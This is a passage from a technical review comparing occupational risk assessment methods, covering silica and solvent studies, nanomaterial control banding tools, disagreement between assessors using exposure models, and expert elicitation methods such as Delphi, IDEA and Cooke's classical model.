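| Risk index | 1 | 7 | 15 | 44 |
| Hazard grading | 2 | 6 | 59 | No such tier |
| ICMM | 0 | 15 | 52 | No such tier |
| Synthesis index | 0 | 9 | 58 | 0 |
| Exposure ratio | 0 | 0 | 10 | 57 |

"High" is the top tier in the hazard grading and ICMM methods but the second-highest in the others, so Li and colleagues converted all the ratings to risk ratios and sorted the ratios into five levels. They then measured the agreement between pairs of methods with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

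The correction matters a great deal here, because nearly every post is in a high tier. The ICMM and exposure ratio methods put 50 posts in the top level together and 8 in the next level together, so they agreed on 58. If their ratings had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on more than two thirds of the posts:

Observed agreement: 58 ÷ 67 = 0.87  
Agreement by chance: (52 × 57 + 15 × 10) ÷ 67² = 0.69  
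Kappa: (0.87 − 0.69) ÷ (1 − 0.69) = 0.56 before rounding the inputs

This was the highest kappa in the study. Hazard grading had a kappa of 0.55 with the ICMM method and 0.50 with the exposure ratio. The risk index had kappas from 0.25 to 0.30 with these three methods, values the researchers call poor.

The risk index differs because its formula raises 2 to the power of the exposure ratio. A post at 1.3 times the limit gets a factor of 2.5, and a post at 6.3 times the limit gets a factor of 79. An exposure about five times as high therefore gets a factor more than 30 times as large.

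The synthesis index, a Chinese method related to the Singapore method, had a kappa of about zero with every other method. The conversion doesn't explain this. Matching the ratings by their verbal labels instead of their ratios raises the index's agreement with the ICMM method from 13 posts to 47, but chance agreement rises just as much, so kappa stays at about zero.

The ratings suggest another explanation, because the synthesis index gave every post within a foundry the same rating. A casting post with 15 mg/m³ of silica, 50 times the limit, was "high", and so was a melting post with 0.58 mg/m³ in another foundry. A casting post with 2.3 mg/m³ in a third foundry was only "moderate". Li and colleagues say that the index gives less weight to the concentration because it also considers protective measures and other factors. This makes sense for masks, because an air sample doesn't show their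 effect. But ventilation has already lowered the measured concentration, so an index that also gives credit for it counts it twice.

At one grinding post, the silica level was 0.4 mg/m³, a third above the limit. The risk index and hazard grading rated the hazard mild, the ICMM and synthesis methods rated it moderate, and the exposure ratio rated it high, so a manager could use the same air sample to justify three different levels of urgency.

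The study left out every post below the limit, so it can't show how the methods compare on safer jobs. Leaving out those posts also makes high kappas hard to reach, because fewer tiers are in use and chance alone then produces more agreement.

### Printing and electronics firms

Hu and colleagues applied seven methods to 84 jobs in small printing firms where workers used n-hexane, a solvent that damages nerves. The median risk ratio was 1.0 for *COSHH essentials* and 0.8 for EPA's method. It was 0.6 for the Singapore method without air measurements and for two Chinese indices, 0.4 for the Singapore method with measurements, and 0.25 for the ICMM matrices. Only two pairs of methods had a kappa above 0.2.

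The highest kappa, 0.57, was between the two Chinese indices, which the researchers recommend as practical and reliable. But those indices share most of their inputs, so their agreement is unsurprising and doesn't show that either is accurate.

The conversion also raised some of the results. A Singapore rating of 3 out of 5 means medium risk and has a risk ratio of 0.6. Hu and colleagues put that ratio in the band from 0.6 to 0.8, which they labelled high, while Li and colleagues put it in the middle band in the foundry study. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader who sees only the converted levels would think the printing jobs were riskier.

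Hu and colleagues suggest that EPA's method overestimates the risk because its reference concentration for n-hexane, which they give as 0.002 mg/m³, is so low. With that value, even the lowest concentration in the study, 0.07 mg/m³, would give a quotient of about 8 for a full-time worker, but the lowest quotient they report is 0.02. The published quotients imply a reference concentration of around 0.7 mg/m³, so their explanation relies on a value that they apparently didn't use in the calculation.

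They also argue that the high EPA ratings conflict with the region's record on occupational disease. That record would be a better test than an expert catalogue, but they don't compare the ratings of individual jobs with illness among the people who did them. The record is also not entirely reassuring. In Dongguan, where they worked, chronic n-hexane poisoning made up 17.9% of occupational disease cases from 2009 to 2018, and 13 cleaning workers at one small company fell ill.

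Huang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational health risk assessment of workplace solvents and noise*, rated whole firms instead of jobs. They applied three Chinese methods to ten electronics firms and found no significant correlation between any two methods (coefficients of 0.19, −0.11 and −0.31).

This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds. With ten firms, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. One method also put nine of the ten firms in the same category, so there was hardly any ranking to compare with the other methods.

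Firm D was the only one where a solvent exceeded its legal limit, and its noise was over the limit too. One method put the firm in the top category, but another gave it level 2 of 4. The second method gave its only top rating to firm A, where every solvent was below a tenth of its limit and the noise was within the limit. Each method combined exposure with other factors, such as how well the firm managed occupational health. A regulator planning inspections would start at a different factory depending on which method they used.

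Huang and colleagues preferred the Grading Model because its average risk ratio of 0.34 was close to the "actual" level of 0.38, which they had calculated with the Singapore method for solvents and an ICMM matrix for noise. The Grading Model is built from the same two methods, so a close match was likely. The average also depends on how levels are converted to ratios. The researchers divided by 5, although the model's final matrix never gives a level above 4. Dividing by 4 would have given 0.43.

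### Nanomaterials without exposure limits

Assessors can choose between published limits for solvents and silica, but most engineered nanomaterials, which consist of particles smaller than about 100 nanometres, had no published limits when factories began to use them. *Can Control Banding be Useful for the Safe Handling of Nanomaterials?*, by Eastlake, Zumwalde and Geraci, describes control banding as a strategy for substances with limited toxicological information. Several institutions developed their own versions for nanomaterials.

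Gao, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative differences between common control banding tools for nanomaterials*, compared eight of them. The number of inputs is what each tool asked for when the researchers assessed powdered aluminium oxide:

| Tool | Origin | Main purpose | Inputs | Risk or control bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoSafer | Denmark | Precautionary risk assessment | 27 | 5 |
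| Stoffenmanager Nano | Netherlands | Setting priorities | 24 | 3 |
| CB Nanotool | United States | Risk assessment in research | 20 | 4 |
| ISO | International | Controlling risks at work | 17 | 5 |
| ANSES | France | Choosing controls | 17 | 5 |
| Precautionary Matrix | Switzerland | Finding and reducing sources of risk | 15 | 2 |
| European Commission guidance | European Union | Choosing controls | 15 | 4 |
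| IVAM guidance | Netherlands | Designing controls | 14 | 3 |

A middle result therefore means a priority for action in Stoffenmanager Nano but a set of control measures in the IVAM guidance. The Precautionary Matrix has no middle result.

Gao and colleagues tried the tools on seven real tasks in three factories that made iron oxide, aluminium oxide and calcium carbonate. The two aluminium oxide tasks show how differently the tools treat exposure. Packaging involved 20 kg of powder and took 40 minutes, while separation involved 50 grams and took 15 minutes. Both amounts are far above the CB Nanotool's top cut-off of 100 milligrams. The ISO method puts them in different categories because its top category starts at a kilogram. The ANSES exposure band depends only on the material's physical form and dustiness, not on the amount.

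The factories and the researchers could supply about 99% of the exposure information the tools required, but only 79% of the hazard information. For iron oxide and aluminium oxide, they could answer just over half of the hazard questions in the CB Nanotool. The missing answers included some that an assessor most needs, such as whether the nanoscale form causes cancer or asthma.

To test the hazard bands, the researchers ranked aluminium oxide as the most toxic of the three materials and calcium carbonate as the least. The CB Nanotool, ANSES and European Commission bands followed the same order, but NanoSafer put all three in one band. The comparison favours some of the tools because the ranking was partly based on official hazard classifications that those tools also use as inputs.

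The exposure test is more convincing because it compared the tools with data they hadn't used. Gao and colleagues counted airborne particles near the workers and found that the exposure scores from Stoffenmanager Nano, the CB Nanotool and NanoSafer correlated well with the counts. But with seven tasks, one unusual reading could change the result. The final ranking adds points for nine equally weighted criteria, such as ease of use and sensitivity. The CB Nanotool came first with 19 points and Stoffenmanager Nano second with 17. These totals have the same weakness as any sum of ordinal ratings, and a user who cared mainly about missing data would have chosen a different tool.

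In an earlier test, *A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials* found that the hazard and exposure results from NanoSafer, Stoffenmanager Nano, the CB Nanotool and the Precautionary Matrix differed from each other and from experimental data. Safety data sheets didn't always contain the necessary hazard information, so users of some tools had to rely on expert judgement. *Control banding tools for occupational exposure assessment* (2016) concludes that the tools' inputs and outputs are too different to compare or combine directly.

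*Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles* applied eight tools to the same task with nanoscale silica, titanium dioxide, silver, carbon nanotubes, graphene and cellulose. Several tools recommended the strictest controls for all six materials, mainly because of the hazard band. Most tools didn't explain how to tell a very dusty powder from a slightly dusty one. Where exposure limits had been proposed, the recommended controls were generally at least as strict as the limits required, and none were weaker than local exhaust ventilation.

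This caution is probably the right kind of error for a laboratory that has to protect its staff before the toxicology is complete. It is less helpful to a firm that handles all six materials and can afford only one new enclosure this year.

The OECD designed a stricter test of nanomaterial exposure tools. It collected 126 cases with measured exposures and aimed for at least 25 comparisons per tool. To pass, a tool's estimates had to have a rank correlation above 0.6 with the measurements, and no more than 10% of the measurements could exceed the estimates. Unlike the tests based on risk ratios, this test needs no conversion table, and it fails a tool that ranks the tasks correctly but underestimates every exposure.

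### Separating the sources

Researchers who compare methods usually change several things at once. Some of the comparisons above hold enough constant to narrow down the cause:

| Comparison | Same for both methods | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylene, EPA and Singapore | Air measurement | Reference value and rule | Level 5 and level 2 |
| 36 Korean substances | Air measurements | Reference values and rule | Same tier for 8 |
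| Foundries, risk index and exposure ratio | Air measurements and limit | Rule and ratings of working conditions | Kappa of 0.27 |
| Printing, Singapore with and without measurements | Hazard rating and formula for combining it with exposure | Source of the exposure rating | Medium risk for 14% and 95% of jobs |

The last row shows how much the exposure input can change the ratings. With air measurements, the Singapore method put 12 of the 84 printing jobs at level 3 and the rest lower. When Hu and colleagues rated the same jobs from exposure points instead, 80 were at level 3. The solvent evaporates easily and the workers used it all week, so the points were high even where little of it reached the air.

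Personal opinion probably explains little of this difference, since vapour pressure and working hours are matters of fact. A more likely explanation is that a description of a job is a poorer guide to exposure than a measurement.

Reference values account for the largest gaps between EPA's method and the others, at least for xylene. They can't explain the differences in the foundry results, because every method there used the same silica limit. Those differences come mostly from the formulas and cut-offs, and partly from ratings such as how well the protective measures worked.

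All of these studies involved judgement. Assessors had to decide how serious the consequences of silica exposure were for the ICMM matrix, and how good the ventilation was in each printing shop. But the studies report only one rating per method and case, so they don't show how much of the disagreement came from the assessors.

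## How far assessors disagree about the same case

Other researchers have given several people the same method and the same case to measure how much of the disagreement comes from the assessors. The most thorough of these tests used the tools that predict exposure for REACH registrations.

### 146 users of the same tools

The largest test was another part of the ETEAM project. Lamb and colleagues gave 146 people short descriptions of workplaces and asked them to estimate exposure in those jobs with simple tools, including ECETOC TRA and Stoffenmanager. According to BAuA, many participants used such tools routinely. The exercise covered 20 combinations of description and tool and produced 4,066 estimates of exposure through the air or the skin.

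Estimates for the same job differed by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This range exaggerates how far apart two typical users are, because it depends only on the highest and lowest results. If the errors of 100 users are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and two thirds of the users are within a factor of four of the middle, the highest and lowest estimates can be expected to differ by a factor of about a thousand.

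The users made different choices for most of the inputs, but the activity code and the dustiness of the material had the largest effect on the estimates. Mistakes about local exhaust ventilation also affected the estimates. Spinazzè and colleagues note that the users felt less certain about classifying the task than about the other inputs, and less certain about solids than about liquids.

Little of the variation came from people who consistently estimated high or low. The same person could be well above the others on one job and below them on the next, so adjusting the results of cautious and optimistic users would not correct the problem. Experience and command of English didn't explain the differences either.

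Schlueter and Tischer report that users disagreed more about the jobs with fuller descriptions, although those jobs may have been harder to classify. The tools that users found easier to learn didn't give more consistent results.

### Visiting the workplace

People who work from a written description can't look at the machine or ask the worker a question. Landberg, Berg and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison and Evaluation of Multiple Users' Usage*, removed that limitation by taking 13 users of Stoffenmanager to companies in the wood, printing, metal foundry and spray-painting industries. All 13 visited each company on the same occasion and made their own assessments.

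The highest estimate for a job was still between 2 and 100 times the lowest. The users had the most trouble with four influential inputs: the type of task, whether the source was in the worker's breathing zone, personal protection, and control measures.

Stoffenmanager also has a control-banding part, in which users' results for the same job often fell into two risk bands. A manager who saw only the bands would know that users disagreed by one step, but not whether their exposure estimates differed by a factor of 2 or 100.

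Six occupational hygienists also agreed on a joint assessment of each job. The measured median exposure was higher than the resulting estimate for only two jobs, and only slightly, so Landberg and colleagues concluded that the model performed well even though its users' assessments varied widely. Like the American validation study by Lee and colleagues, this comparison tested the model with agreed inputs. A company that relies on one employee may get a much worse estimate.

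### Training

Schinkel and colleagues tested how training affected users of the Advanced REACH Tool (ART). Their 54 participants assessed four jobs before a one-day workshop, received three hours of training, and then assessed four more. The instructors had prepared a reference estimate for each job.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of total variation that comes from differences between the cases rather than between the assessors. Agreement was good before the training and almost perfect afterwards, but only 42% of the post-training assessments were within a factor of three of the reference estimate.

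Both results can be true because the coefficient depends on how much the jobs differ. If one job has a thousand times the exposure of another, assessors can misjudge both by a factor of five and still clearly distinguish them. The 42% is more useful for comparing one job with a limit. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and centred on the reference estimates, it implies a standard deviation equal to a factor of about seven. The reference estimates were also judgements, so the figure measures disagreement with the instructors rather than distance from the true exposure.

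Fransman (2017), in *How Accurate and Reliable Are Exposure Models?*, notes that training is emphasised for hygienists who measure workplace air, but that there is no similar requirement for people who use exposure tools. Galea, Paini and colleagues, in *Reflection on the landscape of education in the area of exposure modelling*, found that Europe still had no formal training programme for exposure modelling. About two thirds of the 88 respondents to their 2023 survey had taken a course, but these courses mostly covered particular models and lasted a day or less.

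### Which inputs people agree on

Savic, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-assessor Agreement for TREXMO and Its Models Outside the Translation Framework*, looked at the inputs one by one. They recruited 18 assessors, who had worked in occupational hygiene for five years on average, and used six jobs from a NIOSH database. Six people chose the inputs for each job by hand. The table gives the percentage of pairs of assessors who picked the same option:

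| Input | Stoffenmanager | ECETOC TRA |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, for powders | 16% | 13% |
| Activity, for vapours | 53% | 89% |
| Dustiness | 47% | 58% |
| Ventilation | 94% general, 76% local | 42% |
| Task duration | 100% | 94% |

The percentages depend partly on the number of options. ECETOC TRA has three levels of dustiness, so people picking at random would agree a third of the time. For activities with powders, Stoffenmanager's 16% is hardly better than chance. ECETOC TRA's 13% is slightly better than chance because its list of activities is much longer.

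The estimates varied accordingly, with a standard deviation that averaged 104% of the mean for Stoffenmanager and 97% for ECETOC TRA. Assessors agreed better on most of ART's inputs. The researchers think this may be because ART explains the options with pictures and examples. But ART's estimates varied about as much as the others, probably because they are more sensitive to changes in the inputs.

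The study's main purpose was to test TREXMO, a web tool that translates inputs for one exposure model into inputs for another. When assessors described the jobs in ART and TREXMO translated their choices into ECETOC TRA, the average standard deviation fell from 97% to 48% of the mean. For one job, all the estimates were the same.

This improvement can occur even if assessors don't judge the job more consistently. ART distinguishes between "fine dust" and "extremely fine dust", but TREXMO translates both as high dustiness on ECETOC TRA's coarser scale. Two assessors who disagree about which category fits the powder then get the same estimate. Different people also used each approach, and there were six assessors per job, so some of the change may be due to chance.

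Results can differ even when the inputs are the same. Spinazzè and colleagues describe a small check in which TREXMO and Stoffenmanager gave the same result for only 1 of 20 scenarios. The difference came from the software rather than the assessor, because TREXMO contained an older version of the Stoffenmanager model.

### Hospital teams and words for probability

Teams that use an index have to decide what to rate before they score anything. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, asked two teams of British hospital staff, working separately, to analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams' severity and detection ratings and their risk priority numbers also differed markedly, so they prioritised different failures.

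Two teams are too few to show how much hospitals in general would disagree, but the study does show that teams can disagree about which failures to list. This couldn't have emerged in the exposure studies, because their participants received a ready-made list of jobs. A more precise rating scale wouldn't remove this disagreement, because a failure that a team never lists gets no score.

People can also agree on a word for probability while meaning different things by it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people to read sentences from the climate panel's reports and say what probabilities the words meant. The panel defines "likely" as a probability above 66% and "very likely" as one above 90%. The readers' interpretations differed from these definitions even when they had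 the definitions in front of them. They tended to choose probabilities nearer the middle of the scale, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended.

These people were reading ratings, whereas an assessor assigns them, but the same ambiguity affects a risk matrix whose rows have only verbal labels. One assessor may choose "likely" for a probability of 60% and another for 90%, and they will appear to agree in the matrix. Two others may both put the probability at 70% but choose different rows.

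Disagreement between assessors can depend as much on how a scale is presented as on the case itself. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, assessors estimated how far flaws in clinical trials had distorted the results. On a plain scale, the intraclass correlation was 16% for one set of trials and 19% for another. When the assessors marked their answers on a distribution of bias taken from data, it rose to 65% and 79%. The estimates for the first set are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0 to 67% on the plain scale and 33 to 92% on the distribution. Still, many of the assessors seem to have differed over how to use the plain scale, and not only over the trials.

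### How a difference in inputs reaches the result

The same disagreement can have a large effect in one method and none in another. In a model that multiplies its inputs, if one user sets a factor twice as high as another user does, the estimate doubles. The effect is easy to see if somebody compares the two estimates.

An index can amplify small differences or suppress them. If one team gives a failure 4 points for severity, occurrence and detection, and another gives it 6 points for each, the risk priority numbers are 64 and 216. The Singapore formula for chemicals does the opposite, because its roots shrink the differences. In the earlier example with a risk of 3.9, changing only the points for control measures has this effect:

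4 points: √(4 × 3.8) = 3.9, which rounds to 4  
2 points: √(4 × 3.2) = 3.6, which rounds to 4  
1 point: √(4 × 2.7) = 3.3, which rounds to 3

The first two assessors appear to agree because they reach the same risk level, but one gives the controls twice as many points as the other. The second and third differ by one point, which puts their ratings one risk level apart.

In control banding too, a disagreement between assessors may or may not change the recommended control. Suppose two users of *COSHH essentials* rate the dustiness of a powder differently, so that one puts the job in the second exposure band and the other puts it in the third. If the powder is in hazard group A, the scheme recommends general ventilation to both users. If it is in group C, the scheme recommends engineering controls to one and containment to the other.

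### Two assessors and a tenfold tier

How often would independent assessors put the same hazard in different tiers? Suppose a risk estimate is the product of four inputs, and each assessor's error in each input has a standard deviation of 0.25 in log10, a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the variances of independent errors also add:

Standard deviation of one input: 0.25, or a factor of 10^0.25 = 1.8  
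Standard deviation of the result: √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5, or a factor of 10^0.5 = 3.2  
Standard deviation of the difference between two assessors: √(2 × 0.5²) = 0.71, or a factor of 5.1

If an assessor who overestimates one input tends to overestimate all of them, the uncertainty can reach a factor of 10 instead of 3.2.

Now suppose that each tier covers a tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 3.2 are half a tier apart, so they fall in the same tier half of the time, depending on where the boundary lies. Averaging over all the possible differences gives:

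Same tier: 49%  
Neighbouring tiers: 46%  
Two or more tiers apart: 5%

The calculation assumes that the assessors' errors are independent and normally distributed on a log10 scale, and that the true value is equally likely to be anywhere in a tier on that scale. It also leaves out the open-ended tiers at the top and bottom of many schemes. Assessors agree more often about a hazard far inside an open-ended tier, because there is only one boundary to cross and it is far away. They also agree more often when they share a mistaken assumption, because it biases their estimates in the same direction.

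The assumed uncertainty is plausible for exposure tools. Savic and colleagues found a standard deviation of roughly 100% of the mean, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3 if estimates follow a lognormal distribution. The ART results imply a factor of about seven.

Wider tiers make the same two assessors agree more often:

| Range covered by each tier | Chance that both choose the same tier |
|---|---|
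| Threefold | 26% |
| Tenfold | 49% |
| Hundredfold | 72% |

The assessors' estimates are equally far apart in all three rows. Frequent agreement on tiers is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless the tiers are narrow enough to matter for the decision.

Tiers also distort the size of a disagreement. With a boundary at 10, estimates of 11 and 90 fall in the same tier, while estimates of 9 and 11 fall in different ones. Assessors are therefore more likely to discuss the second difference, although the first is much larger. More careful judgement doesn't fully solve this. If the result were uncertain by a factor of only 1.3, two assessors would almost always agree about a hazard in the middle of a tenfold tier, but they would still disagree half the time about one exactly on the boundary.

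Such differences are visible in a model's results, but not once each result is reported only as above or below a limit. If a job's true exposure is three times the limit and assessors' results vary by a factor of 3.2, about 17% of assessors will conclude that the job is safe. A tool that deliberately overestimates exposure by a factor of three reduces this to about 3%. But if results vary by a factor of 10 instead of 3.2, the share returns to about 17% even with the overestimate. Schlueter and Tischer have this concern about the simple tools. They think the spread between users probably outweighs the built-in overestimation.

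### When the assessor prefers one answer

In practice, assessors may know which rating leads to an expensive response, and their employer may have to pay for it. Fransman points out that a mistaken verdict of "safe" can damage workers' health, while a mistaken "unsafe" can lead a company to spend money on excessive controls. A company that rates its own workplace therefore has a financial reason to prefer a mistaken "safe".

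Incentives can also raise ratings. A safety manager who has long wanted a new extraction system may welcome a high rating, and an assessor who expects to be blamed for an accident has a reason to rate cautiously.

Boundaries concentrate these incentives. An employer gains little from lowering an estimate from 60 to 50 if both values require the same controls, but may avoid the whole expense by lowering it from 12 to 9.8 when the limit is 10. In a model that multiplies four inputs, reducing each of them by 5% is enough:

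12 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.8

Honest assessors in the example above differ by far more than 5% on each input, so nobody could tell from one assessment whether the employer had influenced it. The assessor may not notice the influence either. Someone who rechecks the inputs after getting 12, but not after getting 9, will produce too many results below the limit, even if each correction seems reasonable.

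There is better evidence that such incentives exist than of how they affect ratings. Krisper estimates how much a car company can save when one rating keeps it out of the strictest safety class, but this doesn't show how often engineers choose the lower rank for that reason. AI developers that assess their own models have a similar conflict of interest.

The reliability studies can't show whether money affects ratings either. The participants in Lamb and colleagues' exercise assessed written descriptions, so they didn't have to pay for any controls. Savic and colleagues list motivation, along with a preference for middle or extreme values, among the influences they couldn't measure with only 18 assessors. Assessors in these studies disagreed a great deal even without a financial reason to do so.

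Researchers could look for that effect in a large set of real assessments. Honest errors should scatter estimates on both sides of a limit, whereas deliberate or unconscious shading should leave too many just below it and too few just above. Such a cluster wouldn't prove shading, because companies also install controls until they meet a limit, so an independent assessor would need to repeat some of the cases. The test also requires the numerical estimates, because if an organisation keeps only the tiers, a 12 that was lowered to 9.8 looks the same as any other "medium".

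## Eliciting and combining expert judgements

When nobody has measured an exposure, or a failure has never happened, an organisation has to rely on judgement. It can still reduce disagreement between assessors and check each assessor's accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Anchors, training and independent ratings

The simplest step is to define each category with numbers. Standardised words aren't enough, because organisations define them differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as a probability of 66 to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66 to 100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60 to 90% at NATO.

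Putting the numbers next to the word helps, because a separate conversion table makes only a slight difference, according to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. In an experiment reported in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 1,202 people read an invented intelligence assessment. Those who saw a numerical range, with or without a word, agreed significantly better with the intended meaning than those who saw only words. This is only indirect evidence about assessors, who assign ratings instead of reading them.

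Assessors can choose the wrong category even when the categories have clear numerical boundaries. American occupational hygienists rate exposure by its 95th percentile, using four bands: up to 10% of the occupational exposure limit, 10 to 50%, 50 to 100%, and above the limit. In *Using checklists and algorithms to improve qualitative exposure judgment accuracy*, Arnold, Stenzel and colleagues (2016) asked practising hygienists and students to choose bands from written job descriptions. Only 33% of the 85 answers were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

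Arnold and colleagues then gave participants an hour's training and a checklist. For a vapour, the user starts with the concentration in saturated air, reduces it tenfold for each step up in ventilation or containment, and compares the result with the limit. With the checklist, 63% of 195 answers were right. The study had no control group, and participants assessed some jobs twice, so seeing a job again may explain part of the improvement.

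Training also seems to help when hygienists have a few measurements. In *Effect of Training on Exposure Judgment Accuracy of Industrial Hygienists* (2012), Vadali, Ramachandran and colleagues taught 49 hygienists simple rules for estimating a 95th percentile from small data sets. Their accuracy on real tasks rose from 46% to 69%. But 18 of the 22 tasks belonged in the top band, so any training that made people choose higher bands would have improved the results. A separate test with invented data, in which accuracy rose from 48% to 67%, is more convincing because the hygienists got new data sets after the training.

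According to *Wishful Thinking*, many assessors start from a mental picture of average exposure and adjust it for the job. Two people with different starting points can make the same adjustments and still reach different ratings. Practice on jobs with known exposures before the assessment may partly correct this.

Asking assessors to write down their ratings before discussing them takes almost no extra effort. It prevents the first or most senior speaker from influencing the others' initial ratings, and it lets the organisation see how much the assessors disagreed. The Delphi and IDEA protocols build on this idea.

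### Delphi and IDEA

A typical Delphi study has four steps:

1. A facilitator sends the same questions to several experts, who answer privately.
2. The facilitator returns a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts reconsider and answer again.
4. The process continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a newer version with a direct discussion:

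1. The experts learn about the questions, look for evidence and privately give their first estimates.
2. They discuss the anonymous results, explain their reasoning and clear up ambiguous terms.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

The experts don't have to reach a consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. It cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA performed well against prediction markets.

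The first step can also improve the questions. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts estimated how different land uses affect African plants and animals. Their comments at the opening meeting often led the organisers to regroup the species. If experts interpret a group differently from one another, combining their estimates can't correct this.

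The method of combining the estimates also affects the result. If one expert's 90% range for a concentration is 1 to 3 mg/m³ and another's is 7 to 9, averaging the endpoints gives 4 to 6, a range that both experts consider unlikely. Pooling their probability distributions gives a range of roughly 1 to 9 and preserves the disagreement.

According to *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, the protocol recommends averaging, which is simpler than pooling, although the evidence is mixed on whether it performs as well. Colson and Cooke (2017) are more critical of averaging in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They report that a statistical test rejected the averaged ranges in 18 of 33 expert studies, which they attribute to overconfidence.

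### Cooke's classical model

Pooling often gives every expert the same weight. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the 1980s, the weights depend on how well the experts answer seed questions, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator based the seed questions on past changes in food prices.

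For each question, an expert usually gives a 5% value, a median and a 95% value. A well-calibrated expert should find that 5% of the true answers fall below the first value, 45% between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas, which in plain terms are:

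Mismatch = 2 × number of seed questions × sum of [observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)]  
Calibration = probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have at least this much mismatch  
Information = sum of [expected share × ln(expected share ÷ interval's share of the full range)]  
Weight = calibration × information, divided by the total for all experts

The analyst calculates the information for each question by summing over the four intervals, then averages across questions. The full range for a question runs from the lowest to the highest of the experts' values and the true answer, plus a 10% margin at each end. An expert with narrower intervals gets a higher information score. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions.

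Suppose only Anna and Ben, two members of a larger panel, pass the cut-off. They have answered ten seed questions, each with a full range of 0 to 100:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, median and 95% values for every question | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.15 | 0.12 |
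| Weight | 57% | 43% |

For example, the calculations for Anna's calibration and Ben's information are:

Anna's mismatch: 2 × 10 × [0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45)] = 1.5  
Anna's calibration: 0.68, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom  
Ben's information: 0.1 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.1) = 1.15

If Anna then gives a 20% probability that an unmeasured exposure is above its limit, and Ben gives 5%, the pooled probability is 0.57 × 20% + 0.43 × 5%, or about 14%.

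Ben keeps 43% of the weight because his ranges are so narrow, even though four of the ten true answers fell outside his 90% ranges. If one more answer had fallen below his ranges and one more above, his calibration score would have been about 0.002 and his weight about 1%. Colson and Cooke say calibration scores typically vary by a factor of about 10,000 in a panel of five experts with ten seed questions, so calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does.

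There is some evidence that the scores reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution did significantly better than students on both calibration and information when the questions were technical. The method takes more work than a simple average, and Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

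### The dispute over weighting experts

In 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) than equal weights. But the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* raises this objection to earlier comparisons and adds that judging performance weighting by its own formula may also favour it.

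A fairer test calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and checks the forecasts on the others. In 2008, Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the comparison to 40.

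Cooke replied that omitting one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst omits one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the forecast for the omitted tail falls to 32%. The bias is real, but the example makes it look large because both experts are equally wrong, and it would matter less if one expert were clearly better.

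Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, and averaged over all such splits. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. The probability of at least 26 wins would be about 0.001 if neither method were better. The average advantage was much smaller than before, with a ratio of 1.44 rather than 3.36.

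That advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On the omitted questions, performance weights had about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights but twice the information, so their combined score, the product of the two, was about 1.5 times as high. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid missing a dangerous value may reasonably prefer equal weights, because the combined score can be higher for a narrower range even if it is less well calibrated.

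Other measures avoid that formula. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true answer than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions, although these came from overlapping splits of only 62 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that medians from performance-weighted pools improved on a simpler combination of the experts' medians by 58%, compared with 29% for equally weighted pools. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote two of these favourable analyses, so an independent replication would be valuable, but it would need careful checking because researchers' programs have produced different scores from the same data.

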